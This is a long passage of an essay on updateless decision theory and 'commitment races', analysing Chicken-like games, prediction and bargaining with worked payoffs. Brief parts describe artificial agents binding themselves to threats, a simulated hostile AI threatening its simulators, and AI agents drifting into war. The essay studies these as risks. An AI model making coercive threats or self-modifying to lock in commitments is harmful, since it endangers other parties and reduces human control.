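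## Why deciding first looks advantageous

An updateless agent does much better against an updateful opponent than against another updateless one, because an updateful opponent learns what the agent will do and chooses its best response. Demski points out in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* that UDT can bully such an opponent in Chicken-like games, or refuse to give way to bullies.

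### One updateless player against a responsive one

Suppose Column works out Row's policy and then chooses the best action against it. Row sees Column's action before choosing its own. Row's prior describes Column correctly, so Row can predict Column's response to each of Row's four deterministic policies.

| Row's policy in Chicken | Column's best action | Row's payoff | Column's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
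| Always Swerve | Straight | 1 | 4 |
| Do the opposite of Column | Straight | 1 | 4 |
| Do the same as Column | Swerve | 3 | 3 |
| Always go Straight | Swerve | 4 | 1 |

Row chooses "always go Straight", and Column Swerves because a payoff of 1 is better than 0. Randomizing would not help Row. If Row goes Straight with a probability s above 1/2, Column still Swerves and Row gets 3 + s, which is highest when s is 1.

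An updateful Row would do the opposite of Column, since that is always the best reply once Column has acted. Column could exploit this by going Straight. An updateless Row would keep going Straight even after seeing Column go Straight, although it would then lose 1. Column knows this and Swerves, so Row never takes that loss. A milder policy is to copy Column, so that Row does not give way if Column goes Straight and does not take advantage if Column Swerves.

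In Battle of the Sexes, the same reasoning leads Row to play A whatever Column does. Column then gets 1 from A and 0 from B, so it plays A and Row gets 2. If Row's policy were instead to match Column's choice, Column would choose B and Row would get only 1. Giving way is worse for Column than the mixed equilibrium in Chicken but better in Battle of the Sexes, so Column has more reason to resist Row's commitment in Chicken.

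Row's prior may also be wrong about Column. Suppose Column responds to Row's policy with probability c and otherwise insists on its own favourite outcome. Row's expected payoff from committing is then 4c in Chicken and 2c in Battle of the Sexes. Whether committing is worth the risk depends on what Row would get without it.

| What Row would otherwise get | Chicken: commit if c is above | Battle of the Sexes: commit if c is above |
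|---|---|---|
| The payoff from giving way | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| The payoff in the mixed equilibrium | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| The payoff if both players are accommodating | 3/4 | 0 |

Chicken is the better game in which to commit if the alternative is giving way, at least with these payoffs. But a failed commitment does relatively more damage in Chicken if the alternative is the mixed equilibrium or mutual accommodation. Two accommodating drivers both Swerve and get 3 each, whereas a failed commitment leads to a crash. In Battle of the Sexes, two players who defer to each other already get 0, so a failed commitment leaves them no worse off. A crash can also be far worse than in the table. With the payoffs in Schwarz's textbook, where a crash gives each player −10, Row should commit only if c is above 9/11, even if the alternative is giving way.

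### Logical time

Demski describes UDT as deciding "before" other agents in logical time. One decision comes before another in logical time if whoever makes the second takes the first into account, regardless of when each is made. For example, a chess player considers moving a bishop, plays out the next few moves mentally, sees that they lead to a loss, and leaves the bishop where it is. The imagined game is logically earlier than the real move because the real move depends on it, even though the imagined game never takes place.

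Row's policy comes first in Chicken because Column's choice depends on it. If Column acts on Monday based on a prediction of what Row will do on Friday, Row still goes first in this sense. This notion of order is informal, and it can contain loops, since two agents may each take the other into account. In a Nash equilibrium, each player responds to the other as if choosing second.

Being logically first isn't always an advantage. In rock-paper-scissors, the first player loses to anyone who can predict their move. Demski therefore says that a UDT agent wants the *option* of moving first. Deciding on a policy early does no harm if one of the available policies is to wait and respond to what the other player does. An agent able to predict its opponent would choose that policy in rock-paper-scissors, but in Chicken against a responsive Column, waiting and responding is one of the two worst policies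 in the table.

Other players can take an agent's decision into account only if they can work out what it will be. This favours agents that decide in simple and predictable ways. A powerful agent can fully simulate a simple one, but not vice versa. The powerful agent can therefore base its choice on exactly what the simple agent does, so the simple agent in effect moves first. The simple agent needs to know only roughly how the powerful one works, for example that it will predict the simple agent's choice and respond as well as it can.

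Simplicity also has drawbacks. Demski notes that choosing a whole policy is harder than choosing one action, yet an agent that wants to be logically early has to choose its policy faster and by simpler means. An agent that deliberately simplifies itself also needs its opponent to know that it has, as with any other commitment.

### Agent Simulates Predictor

Gary Drescher's problem Agent Simulates Predictor is a small example in which the more powerful reasoner loses. It is a variant of Newcomb's problem, in which a closed box may hold $1,000,000, depending on what a predictor expects the agent to do, and a second box always holds $1,000. In the standard problem, the predictor knows the agent in great detail. Here the predictor has only a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and computing power, while the agent can simulate the predictor completely.

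The agent simulates the predictor and learns what it has predicted. The agent then treats the contents of the closed box as settled and takes both boxes, because doing so brings an extra $1,000 either way. The predictor cannot simulate the agent, but it knows that the agent will simulate it and then treat the prediction as fixed. It can infer that the agent will take both boxes, so it leaves the closed box empty. The agent gets $1,000, while an agent that predictably took only the closed box would have got $1,000,000.

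UDT avoids updating on observations, but the agent still makes this mistake because it learned the prediction by calculation. Demski treats thinking longer as a kind of updating, and regards UDT's trouble with this kind of updating as closely related to its trouble with other agents.

A game devised by Slepnev is closer to Chicken. A LessWrong post, *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, quotes Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein's (2015) description of it. A human and a UDT agent that can simulate the human each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. The human doesn't quite know how UDT works but has heard that UDT agents predict very well, so the human writes 9 and expects the agent to write 1. The agent predicts the 9 and writes 1, because $1 is better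 than nothing.

The post then lowers the limit from 10 to 3. If each player chooses between 1 and 2, each gets the number they wrote in dollars, unless both write 2, in which case neither gets anything. A commenter noticed that this is nearly Chicken. The only difference is that a player who writes 1 gets $1 whatever the other does, whereas a driver who Swerves prefers the other to Swerve too.

Another commenter asked why the UDT agent doesn't modify itself to always write 9. If it did so early enough, and the human knew, the human's best reply would be to write 1. But the agent in the example has already calculated what the human will write, and it treats that number as fixed when choosing its own.

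### A proof-based agent in Chicken

A commenter under Demski's post doubted that thinking more would let others exploit an agent, and defined an agent precisely enough to test this. For each action, the agent finds the highest payoff it can prove that the action guarantees. It then takes the action with the highest guaranteed payoff. The agent is idealized, since no ordinary program can check every possible proof.

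In Chicken, Swerving always guarantees at least 1. Going Straight guarantees only 0, unless the agent can prove that the opponent will Swerve if it goes Straight, in which case the guarantee is 4. The agent therefore goes Straight if it has such a proof and Swerves otherwise. Its behaviour depends on the opponent as follows:

- Against an opponent that always goes Straight, it Swerves and gets 1.
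- Against an opponent that Swerves if and only if the agent goes Straight, it goes Straight and gets 4.
- Against an opponent that goes Straight if the agent is the kind that gives way to fixed Straight players, it Swerves and gets 1.
- Against a copy of itself, it Swerves and both get 3.

Oddly, the agent in the last result cannot prove that it will Swerve against its copy. If it could, it would know that the copy will Swerve too, and would go Straight. It would then have proved something false, which is impossible in a sound proof system.

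Wei Dai asked the commenter to imagine being a human driver facing this agent, which has far more computing power and can simulate the human within its proofs. Dai would go Straight in that position. The agent would work this out, find that it could guarantee 1 by Swerving and only 0 otherwise, and Swerve. The commenter's agent therefore loses to a weaker player who understands roughly how it works, just as the UDT agent loses to the human who writes 9.

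The commenter accepted this, but added that Dai's plan relies on the agent's proof system being consistent. An inconsistent system can prove anything, including that Dai will Swerve, and the agent might then go Straight. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. A human who assumes the system is consistent can therefore predict the agent better than the agent can predict itself. So the simpler player's advantage may depend partly on what it assumes. Slepnev's formal version of Agent Simulates Predictor is similar, since the agent has more computing power but the predictor has stronger axioms.

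### Crashing into opponents who chose to be stubborn

To deal with players like Dai, the commenter proposed distinguishing between a boulder and a driver who locks the steering wheel on purpose. The agent should Swerve for a "madman" who goes Straight by nature, but crash into one who became stubborn only because UDT gives way to madmen. Players then no longer benefit from becoming stubborn, and in the commenter's words the agent can "retroactively erase the situation".

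How well this works depends on how many opponents are stubborn by nature, if the agent can't tell them from strategic opponents, who become stubborn only if this benefits them. Suppose the agent's prior gives probability n to opponents who are stubborn by nature. If the agent always gives way, every opponent goes Straight and it gets 1. If its policy is to do the same as its opponent, the strategic ones Swerve and it gets 3(1 − n) on average, which is better than 1 as long as n is below 2/3. With Schwarz's harsher payoffs, the agent gets −1 from giving way and −10n from matching, so n must be below 1/10. An agent that could tell the two kinds apart would crash only into strategic opponents who went Straight, so they would have no reason to become stubborn.

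Dai replied that the proposal requires "logical updatelessness", which means being updateless about facts derived by logic and calculation as well as about observations. When the agent chooses, it may already have proved that its opponent goes Straight. If it treats this as fixed, crashing gives it 0 and Swerving gives it 1, so it Swerves. To crash, it has to evaluate its policy as if it had not yet found the proof, so that the opponent's choice still depends on what the agent would do.

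Counterfactual mugging requires something similar, but there the agent only has to go back to a prior that gives heads and tails equal probability. If the opponent is deterministic, "my opponent Swerves" may contradict the opponent's code. The agent then needs sensible probabilities for statements it could settle by calculation, and some account of what would follow if a false one were true.

Dai said that UDT does not do this and that nobody knows how to do it in general. According to Demski, the best existing theory of such probabilities, logical induction, gives essentially no guarantees about beliefs formed after only a little calculation. UDT 2, a later version of UDT, decides how long to think before choosing a policy. Demski doesn't consider this a real solution, because UDT 2 has to make that decision using its early and possibly poor beliefs. Crashing into strategic madmen therefore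 seems like a sound goal, but the idea doesn't explain how an agent could achieve it.

### Commitment with and without prediction

The advantage of limiting one's own choices was well known before anyone discussed UDT. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a bargainer can gain by visibly giving up an option. In the usual example from Chicken, a driver throws the steering wheel out of the window. The other driver sees that the first can no longer Swerve, and so has to Swerve instead. A commenter under the post on the Prisoner's Dilemma variant uses Schelling's idea to explain why predictability helps, arguing that having an option may harm you if the mere possibility that you will take it gives the other player a reason to act against you.

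Economists also have a standard model of going first, named after Heinrich von Stackelberg. One firm, the leader, sets its output, and the other, the follower, sees this and sets its own. The leader chooses the output that is best for it given how the follower will respond. Row made the same kind of calculation above, except that it chose a whole policy.

People sometimes reason like Stackelberg leaders even when nobody can observe their choice, choosing as though the other player could anticipate it and respond. Colman, Pulford and Lawrence (2014), in *Explaining Strategic Coordination*, call this "strong Stackelberg reasoning". It explains how players coordinate in the Hi-Lo game, where they get 2 each if both choose High, 1 each if both choose Low, and nothing if they differ. If the other player will match whatever I choose, I should choose High. In two experiments with games that had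 less obvious solutions, Colman and colleagues found this kind of reasoning fairly often in the simpler games, though more basic reasoning, only one step ahead, tended to predominate. In Battle of the Sexes, strong Stackelberg reasoning tells each player to choose their own favourite, so they fail to coordinate if both use it.

Commenters on the Prisoner's Dilemma variant disagreed about whether prediction adds anything to Schelling's account. One was not surprised that the human won, since a believable commitment is powerful in any negotiation, and said the result would be the same if the human wrote 9, showed it to the other player and left the room. Another objected that the human had only made a move, not a commitment. A third replied that deciding in front of a perfect predictor works like a commitment, because it narrows down what the other player thinks you might do.

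The third commenter seems right about the effect on the other player, but relying on prediction differs from throwing away a steering wheel in two important ways. First, a player doesn't need any means of binding itself, only a way of deciding that its opponent can predict. Second, there may be no public event that shows who committed first. If two drivers throw out their steering wheels, a witness can say which one did it earlier, but two players who each expect the other to predict them can both believe that they are first.

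Players can also make more complicated commitments if they can predict what others would have done in other circumstances. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes AI systems that commit to programs which respond to each other. In its example, Alice's program demands everything if it can prove that Bob's program would eventually accept this. Otherwise it accepts no less than half, and fights if they disagree. Alice takes advantage of opponents who provably give way, as the proof-based agent does, but unlike that agent she doesn't give way when no proof is available, so Bob gains nothing by becoming stubborn first.

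### When it helps to predict the other player

Real predictors make mistakes, and a player can take their accuracy into account. Brams and Kilgour (2017), in *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games*, study games in which one player predicts the other's choice correctly with probability p and acts on the prediction. The other player knows p, but not what the prediction is. Suppose Column is the predictor in Chicken. If Row goes Straight, Column Swerves with probability p, so Row expects 4p. If Row Swerves, Column goes Straight with probability p and mistakenly Swerves otherwise, so Row expects

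1·p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 2p.

In Chicken, Row does better by going Straight if the predictor's accuracy, p, is above 1/2, which is better than chance. In Battle of the Sexes, Row expects 2p from A and p from B, so it prefers A at any accuracy above zero.

With Schwarz's harsher payoffs for Chicken, Row should go Straight only if Column's accuracy p is above 5/6, so Column can do worse by becoming a better predictor. If Column is known to be right 80% of the time, Row Swerves and Column gets 0.8 on average. If Column is known to be right 90% of the time, Row goes Straight. Column then usually Swerves but sometimes crashes, and its average payoff falls to −1.9. The extra accuracy hurts Column because Row knows about it and goes Straight in response. Once Row is going Straight, further accuracy helps Column because it crashes less often.

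In the extreme case, which the political scientist Steven Brams called the "paradox of omniscience", a player who can predict perfectly does worse than an opponent who knows this. A commenter on the Prisoner's Dilemma variant wrote that "if you play Chicken with God, then God loses". *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* finds that this happens in Chicken and five other games, out of the 78 distinct games with two players, two actions each and no ties in either player's ranking of the outcomes. The standard Battle of the Sexes isn't among the 78 because each player gets 0 from both ways of failing to match, which is a tie.

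Brams and Kilgour also show how perfect prediction selects an equilibrium when a game has several. The predicted player picks the action that leads to the best equilibrium for itself. If an action could lead to more than one equilibrium, it assumes the predictor will choose the one the predictor prefers. In Chicken, Straight leads to an equilibrium worth 4 to Row and Swerve leads to one worth 1, so Row goes Straight if it is the predicted player. This solves the selection problem only because one player is the predictor and the other isn't.

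In some other games, accurate prediction is good for both players. Brams and Kilgour find eight types of game in which it can lead to an outcome that is at least second-best for each player, even though that outcome is not a pure-strategy equilibrium. In one of these games, the predicted player can choose an outcome worth 3 to itself and 4 to the predictor, or one worth 1 to itself and 3 to the predictor. Both players prefer the first. In Chicken, if Column predicts perfectly, Row can choose an outcome worth 4 to itself and 1 to Column, or one worth 1 to itself and 4 to Column, so their interests are opposed. Accurate prediction is therefore unlikely to hurt the predictor if both players agree on the best outcome that the predicted player can bring about.

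Prediction can also prevent mistakes caused by generosity. *Game theory and omniscience* (2023) discusses a "paradox of altruism", in which players who each try to do what is best for the others make everyone worse off. This happens in Battle of the Sexes when each player chooses the other's favourite and they fail to match. An omniscient Row avoids this by predicting that Column will generously play A, and playing A as well.

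*Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (Chan, 2025) studies agents whose interests partly conflict and who influence each other without communication or any other causal contact. A commenter on related work with language models warned that a model inclined towards superrational cooperation also needs other, possibly quite advanced, capabilities. If it just expects other models to reason as it does, they may exploit it. Such a model could protect itself by predicting when others would not return its cooperation. Being predictable can matter too. Dai pointed out in the discussion with the commenter that an agent that thinks for longer may become too hard to predict, and so miss chances to cooperate with others or exploit them.

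In Chicken, Column might try to avoid exploitation by predicting less. A powerful agent can always use less of its computing power, but this helps only if Row knows about it. If Row still believes that Column is predicting it, Row goes Straight, and Column is more likely to crash if it has chosen not to predict Row.

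## What happens when both agents try to decide first

An updateless agent beats a responsive opponent at Chicken because the opponent learns the agent's policy and gives way. If both players are updateless, each wants the other to respond.

### Committing or waiting

Suppose that before playing Chicken, each player can Commit or Wait. A player who Commits decides to go Straight without learning anything about the other. A player who Waits finds out whether the other has committed, and Swerves if so. If both Wait, they let a fair coin decide who goes Straight, so each has an expected payoff of (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5.

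| Commit or wait | Column: Wait | Column: Commit |
|---|---|---|
| Row: Wait | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 4 |
| Row: Commit | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

This is Chicken again, except that each player now gets 2.5 instead of 3 when both Wait. Each player wants to Commit while the other Waits, and both do worst if both Commit. The players therefore still have to choose between two equilibria.

If Row thinks Column will Commit with probability q, Row expects

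- 4(1 − q) from Committing, and
- 2.5(1 − q) + 1q = 2.5 − 1.5q from Waiting.

Committing is better whenever the other player Commits with probability below 0.6. In the symmetric equilibrium, each player Commits with probability 0.6, so both Commit and crash 36% of the time, and each expects 1.6. In the mixed equilibrium of ordinary Chicken, each player expects 2 and they crash only 25% of the time. The players do worse here even though they have a fair coin available, because they so often Commit before they can use it.

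In Battle of the Sexes, a player commits by insisting on their favourite outcome. A fair coin gives each player 1.5, and committing is better only if q is below 1/3. In the symmetric equilibrium, both players Commit one time in nine and each expects 4/3, twice their payoff in the original game's mixed equilibrium. A lone committer gains only 0.5 over the coin, compared with 1.5 in Chicken.

These equilibria assume that each player knows how likely the other is to Commit, but two updateless agents have only their priors. Suppose each thinks the other will Commit with probability 0.3. Each then expects 2.8 from Committing and 2.05 from Waiting, so both Commit and get 0, even though neither has miscalculated. If both had put the probability at 0.7, both would have Waited and got 2.5 each, although that belief would have been just as wrong. If Row's prior is 0.3 and Column's is 0.7, Row Commits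 and gets 4, while Column Waits and gets 1.

A harsher crash makes commitment less tempting but doesn't rule out the same mistake. With the payoffs in Schwarz's textbook, the coin is worth 0 on average, and committing is better only if q is below 0.1. Two agents who each put q at 0.05 will both Commit, expecting 0.45, and each will get −10.

Suppose the players also had an earlier chance to commit, and reach the game above only if neither took it. If both pass up that chance, each can expect only 1.6 in the symmetric equilibrium, rather than 2.5, so committing at the earlier stage becomes more attractive. The table shows how the symmetric equilibrium changes as the number of stages grows.

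| Chances to commit before the coin | Probability that a player commits at the first chance | Overall chance of a crash | Average payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 2.5 |
| One | 60% | 36% | 1.6 |
| Two | 71% | 53% | 1.18 |
| Three | 74% | 58% | 1.05 |
| Very many | close to 75% | close to 60% | close to 1 |

With many chances to commit, each player's average payoff falls almost to 1, the payoff for Swerving while the other goes Straight. The competition to go first eliminates nearly everything the players could have gained from the coin.

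### Deciding without looking

Demski reaches a similar conclusion in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* by asking what updateless agents know when they choose. He compares UDT to people writing their decisions on slips of paper at the same time, with "no peeking", which would be a poor way to coordinate but is how UDT is meant to work. Agents with other decision theories also have to guess what their opponents will do, but they can base the guess on past experience. An updateless agent picks its policy using a prior that doesn't include this experience.

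Separate agents may not share a prior, and Demski applies this point to moral theories that ask people to choose principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which position in society they will occupy. These theories require everyone to step behind the same veil, but someone who stays behind their own veil cannot tell which veil the others are behind.

But a common prior would not be enough. The two agents who each estimated 0.3 could have had the same prior about how often agents like them commit. They crashed because that prior was wrong about what agents who hold it would do. The only accurate estimate two such agents could share is 0.6, and even then each would have to commit with a probability of exactly 0.6, and they would still crash 36% of the time.

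In Demski's description, an updateless agent wants to announce its commitments first, so that the others have to react. It also wants to understand in detail how they would react, and has to do so without updating on what it finds. When two such agents meet, they are in "a race to make the most uninformed decision". If both choose whole policies in advance, they face the same problem again with more options and less time to think.

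Demski admits that this race is only one way to picture what UDT is meant to do, and that a better picture might generalize better. One tentative suggestion is that agents should learn to be updateless instead of starting from a fixed prior. Two agents' veils seem more likely to be similar if both reflect experience of the same world, but Demski says it is unclear whether this would help the agents coordinate.

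### Commitment races

In a commitment race, each agent gains by binding itself before it learns what the other has done, so both bind themselves too early. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019), the main statement of the problem, concerns agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and do not care how their options came about. Kokotajlo calls such agents both bullies and cowards. They make threats when they expect others to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves, even those created only to exploit them. Concern for reputation usually restrains both tendencies. For example, a child who expects that giving in will invite more bullying won't hand over their lunch money. But reputation may not be enough if the stakes are high or nobody else is watching.

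As with logical time, the race to commit first need not follow clock time. Each agent learns about the others in its own order, and when it makes a choice, it yields to the commitments it has already learned about. Becoming updateless amounts to making many commitments at once, so these agents have a strong incentive to do it early. If others can predict an agent's thoughts and act on those predictions, the agent also can't bluff, which adds to the pressure to commit before thinking further.

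In Kokotajlo's example of a disaster, two artificial agents both resolve to punish bullies but have different standards of fairness. Each sees the other's reasonable request as bullying, and they end up at war even though neither set out to exploit anyone.

Kokotajlo argues that even capable agents may fail to foresee this and choose better commitments. They want to think longer, but they also want to influence others, which pushes them to commit sooner than would otherwise be best, when they may still know too little to see the danger. He compares this to the centipede game, in which players take turns deciding whether to end the game or let the prizes grow. Both do better if the game lasts, but each would rather end it just before the other does. The payoffs alone create this pressure, but its strength depends on how likely an agent thinks it is that others are watching and will give way.

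Kokotajlo also considers the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. He expects artificial agents to find commitments easier to make, since they could alter their own code, and easier to prove to others. Some of them may also be harder to retaliate against and care less about reputation. And people do make brutal threats where there is no authority to stop them. A third objection is that an agent foolish enough to rush into commitments would fall for many similar arguments and be too incompetent to do harm. Kokotajlo hopes so but wouldn't count on it. He does not claim to be certain that races are a big problem. He once resolved to be updateless from then on, and was later glad that he had no way to bind himself to that resolution.

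A commenter on the post pointed out that a commitment achieves nothing unless the other player learns of it. If one driver in Chicken wears a blindfold, the other gains nothing by throwing out the steering wheel. If both wear blindfolds, neither has a reason to throw it out. Kokotajlo replied that putting on a blindfold is itself a kind of commitment, because it means acting on one's prior whatever the other driver does. The other driver can also still see the blindfold and respond to it.

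The blindfold improves matters by removing the reward for committing. But two blindfolded drivers are playing ordinary Chicken again, and each still has to decide whether the other is likely to Swerve. This is Demski's "no peeking" procedure, which the blindfold was supposed to improve on.

### Using information and being manipulated through it

Martín Soto, who worked with Demski on formal models of updateless reasoning, describes the underlying problem as a trade-off. An agent that uses information can respond well to its circumstances, but if its action depends on what another agent does, the other agent gains some control over it. The next table shows this trade-off for Row, who can either best-respond to what it learns about Column or ignore that information and go Straight.

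| Kind of Column | Row uses what it learns | Row goes Straight regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Goes Straight by nature | 1 | 0 |
| Swerves by nature | 4 | 4 |
| Works out Row's policy and responds to it | 1 | 4 |

Row gains 1 by using the information against the first kind of Column and loses 3 by using it against the third. Row should therefore ignore what it learns if the third kind is more than one-third as common as the first. The payoffs don't determine how common each kind is, so Row needs a prior over opponents, and two agents with different priors may reach opposite conclusions.

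Soto thinks the same trade-off arises for facts that an agent works out by thinking. An agent can learn something about what its opponent is likely to do from even elementary game theory. An agent that worries about this might stop thinking after a few seconds and commit while its opinions are still vague. Soto considers this risky, because the agent does very well against opponents who give way and very badly against those who don't. An updateful agent avoids the crash by responding to what it sees, but other agents may take advantage of that.

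An agent could learn everything and only then decide which information to use, but Soto argues that this decision must either depend on the information or not. If it does, an opponent can exploit the dependence. If it doesn't, the agent has chosen in advance which information to use, and is being updateless. There can still be good compromises. For instance, an agent might notice that some subjects are nearly always safe to think about, though whether a subject looks safe also depends on the agent's early beliefs.

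### Whether capable agents would race

Yudkowsky objected to describing updateless agents as afraid of information. In his view, an updateless agent responds to new information as its past self would have wanted, so it never needs to stay ignorant unless another agent would make itself worse off to punish it for learning something.

Soto agreed, and explained that being "scared" to learn was a simplification. An updateless agent can learn anything, but it must decide in advance which of its actions will depend on what it learns. If it expects, given its prior, that others will exploit a certain dependence, it will rule that dependence out. Yudkowsky is right that this makes learning harmless to the agent, as judged by its own prior. But it doesn't lead two agents with different priors to choose compatible policies. The two agents who each estimated 0.3 would still crash if both learned everything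 about each other after fixing their policies.

Yudkowsky also doubts that sane agents would have commitment races at all. He thinks they happen only among agents that respond foolishly to someone who appears committed. His example is a game in which two players divide $10 and get nothing if they fail to agree. If he thinks $5 each is fair and the other player demands $6, he accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player then gets slightly less than $5 on average, so they gain nothing by demanding $6, however early they commit to it.

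The same method works in the commit-or-wait game. If Column Commits, Row can Swerve with a probability just below 5/8, so that Column expects just under 2.5 and would have done better with the coin. They then crash about three times in eight, and Row gets about 0.625 on average instead of the 1 it would get by always Swerving. If Column knows Row's policy and cares only about its own payoff, it never Commits, so Row never takes this loss.

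Soto replied that the method assumes an opponent who will respond in that way. The opponent could instead adopt a policy that punishes Row for having the wrong idea of fairness, hoping that Row will adapt instead. Yudkowsky denied that very intelligent agents would compete to be one level more sophisticated than each other. If an opponent tried this on him, he would refuse to be pushed, however sophisticated the opponent was. For Soto, this leaves open the main question of why most highly capable agents should follow Yudkowsky's rule, though one certainly could. The wish not to reward such attempts is itself an idea of fairness, which agents with other starting beliefs may not share, and refusing an offer also leaves the refusing agent worse off.

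Yudkowsky's confidence comes partly from the Prisoner's Dilemma. He began work on timeless decision theory because he suspected that two perfectly rational agents who knew each other well would find something better than mutual defection, and he recommends a similar suspicion about commitment races. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, both players agree on which outcome is better, and that outcome treats them alike. DiGiovanni raised this difference in the discussion and added that agents in a commitment race lack common knowledge of each other when they choose their policies. Success in the Prisoner's Dilemma is therefore rather weak evidence about Chicken.

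Greater intelligence doesn't obviously solve this problem. Soto draws a comparison with Go, where becoming more capable makes it easier for a machine to beat a human but not a copy of itself. More capable agents can find better ways both to cooperate and to take a larger share, so a further argument is needed to show that the first effect is stronger. Soto thinks it less likely than not that most highly intelligent agents could coordinate easily as soon as they met. However, he expects most deliberation to be safe in practice, so he isn't predicting that races will be the norm.

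The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Kokotajlo agreed that agents worthy of being called rational would probably handle races well, but he worried that the artificial agents people build might not be that rational, especially early on. Wei Dai was less optimistic. He had worked on the problem intermittently since 2009 without much progress, and could not see how to turn Yudkowsky's behaviour in one particular game into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky accepted that there was a basic structural problem he didn't know how to resolve, and said he had only been describing properties that a solution should have.

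Dai did point to one reason the race might slow, from a 2009 discussion. If similar agents reason alike, an agent that decides to think less before committing should expect its opponents to think less too. As in the earlier calculation for correlated players, suppose Row believes that Column will make the same choice as Row with probability r, and will otherwise Wait. Committing is then worth 4(1 − r) to Row and Waiting is worth 2.5, so Row should Wait if r is above 3/8.

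### Updating on calculations but not on observations

Another proposal is for agents to be updateless about observations but to update on what they calculate. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking, so there would be no race to think as little as possible. It would still pay in ordinary counterfactual mugging, but it would refuse if Omega had used a digit of pi instead of a coin and the agent had already calculated the digit. The commenter who suggested this to Soto accepted that loss because such cases seemed unlikely to be common.

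Demski tends to agree. He thinks it is worthwhile to be updateless about ordinary facts but doubts that it makes sense for logical ones. He is uncomfortable treating the two so differently, however.

Soto had two main objections. The first, which he took from the philosopher W. V. Quine, was that there may be no sharp line between what an agent observes and what it calculates, but he was willing to set this aside. The more serious objection was that other agents might not follow the same rule. Soto would give up the advantages of ignoring what he had calculated if he were sure that everyone else would too, but he saw no guarantee of this.

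Choosing whether to update on one's calculations has the same payoffs as the commit-or-wait game, with updating as Waiting and not updating as Committing. When an agent that updates meets one that doesn't, it works out that the other will go Straight, so it Swerves and gets 1 while the other gets 4. Two agents that both ignore their calculations get 0 each if their priors favour going Straight. Two that both update might manage to use the coin and get 2.5 each. The proposal is therefore good advice if both agents will follow it, but each has a reason to ignore it if confident enough that the other will follow it. If the agents cannot choose how they reason, their designers face the same choice.

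The proposal's defender replied that such an agent could still bind itself by other means when it saw a need to. Soto thinks the difficulty would remain, because the agent would have to decide which commitments to make before it had thought much about them, and it might make bad ones.

The proposal removes one cause of haste, because an agent that follows it has no reason to cut its thinking short. It might well lead to fewer crashes if most agents adopted it, but it cannot stop a minority from gaining by deciding first.

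### Committing before simulating the other player

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a LessWrong post from April 2025, argues that agents don't need to rush to commit first (ASI is artificial superintelligence). In its example, a civilization simulates a hostile AI and hears it threaten whoever is running the simulation. If the civilization hasn't committed to anything, it gives in. According to the post, it should therefore have committed beforehand to refuse all threats and to retaliate for any harm. The AI would see this commitment and have no reason to make the threat.

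The author grants that if both sides bind themselves to extreme demands, they will destroy each other, but argues that they have time to avoid this. An agent only has to commit before it looks at the other's commitment, which it can do when it chooses, and before it has thought for so long that nobody else can simulate it. Both sides can therefore think carefully and make moderate demands. The author also thinks they shouldn't worry about simple opponents that are bound to go Straight, because such opponents are either powerless or created by more intelligent agents, in which case the real negotiation is with their creators.

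The post also relies on having more than two options. In its example, each side demands a share of a pie. If both demand 49%, there is no conflict. If both demand 51%, each first cuts the other down to 49%, then destroys another half a percentage point of the other's share for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%. The extra punishment deters an agent from demanding 70% on the chance that the other has asked for only 30%, since it would otherwise lose nothing by trying. If both sides demand a share d above 50% under this rule, each ends up with 200% − 3d, so the loss is small for slightly excessive demands but grows quickly. Each gets 20% if both demand 60%, and nothing if both demand two-thirds.

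The author soon had doubts, and on 13 April gave the solution a 75% chance of working, because it assumes that an agent can settle on a commitment without accidentally imagining the other agent accurately enough to be influenced by its threats. On 16 April, the author described a potentially fatal flaw in the claim that resisting influence is easy.

The flaw concerns an exception that an agent could add to its commitment. The agent could give way only to threats from opponents who committed before they had any idea that it would make this exception. Giving way to them avoids a crash, and it doesn't encourage imitators, because anyone who commits in order to benefit from the exception is excluded from it. So the exception appears worth adding. But if agents add it, an opponent that committed blindly and early wins after all. The opponent can't have committed in order to use the exception,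 since that would have excluded it, but committing early still benefits it.

This flaw seems real, and it doesn't depend much on the agent's prior. In the commit-or-wait game, the exception gains the agent 1 whenever it meets such an opponent and loses it nothing otherwise, as long as its decisions can't affect how many such opponents there are. The exception therefore raises the agent's expected payoff under any prior that meets this condition and gives such opponents positive probability.

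A commenter rejected the condition, using an argument like the earlier one for crashing into drivers who became stubborn on purpose. If most immovable opponents chose to become so in order to win, others will suspect all of them, and the tactic will stop working. The author thought this might be right, but noted that the refusal would have to influence the earlier decision of a mind too simple to simulate the agent that refuses. That might be possible if the complex agent's decision is built from simpler reasoning that the simple agent can imagine. The author still expected the pie rule to stop a small overlap between demands from turning into a disaster, which is a more modest claim than the one in the title.

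### How much depends on the priors

Part of the argument depends only on the payoffs. An earlier stage in which each player can bind itself has the structure of Chicken if a player who commits alone does better than one who uses the coin, and if the worst result for both is that both commit. Kosoy's argument about the rock therefore also applies to rules about when to commit and which information to use.

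Whether two agents crash depends almost entirely on their priors. Suppose agents' estimates of q are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then 60% of agents will Commit, and 36% of randomly chosen pairs will crash. With the harsher payoffs, only 10% will Commit and only 1% of pairs will crash. If every agent's estimate moved from just above the threshold to just below it, the share of pairs that crash would rise from zero to 100%. Neither Kokotajlo nor Soto claims to know which priors are common.

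Giving agents more pessimistic priors isn't enough. Two pessimists do well together because each expects the other to Commit and therefore Waits. But a pessimist gets only 1 against an optimist, who gets 4. A designer who cares only about one agent's payoff and expects most of its opponents to be pessimists therefore has a reason to make it an optimist.

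## Private dice, shared coins and mathematical coin flips

If two updateless agents cannot use their priors to decide who should go Straight, they could choose at random. The outcome then depends largely on whether each agent rolls its own dice or both look at the same coin.

### Private dice

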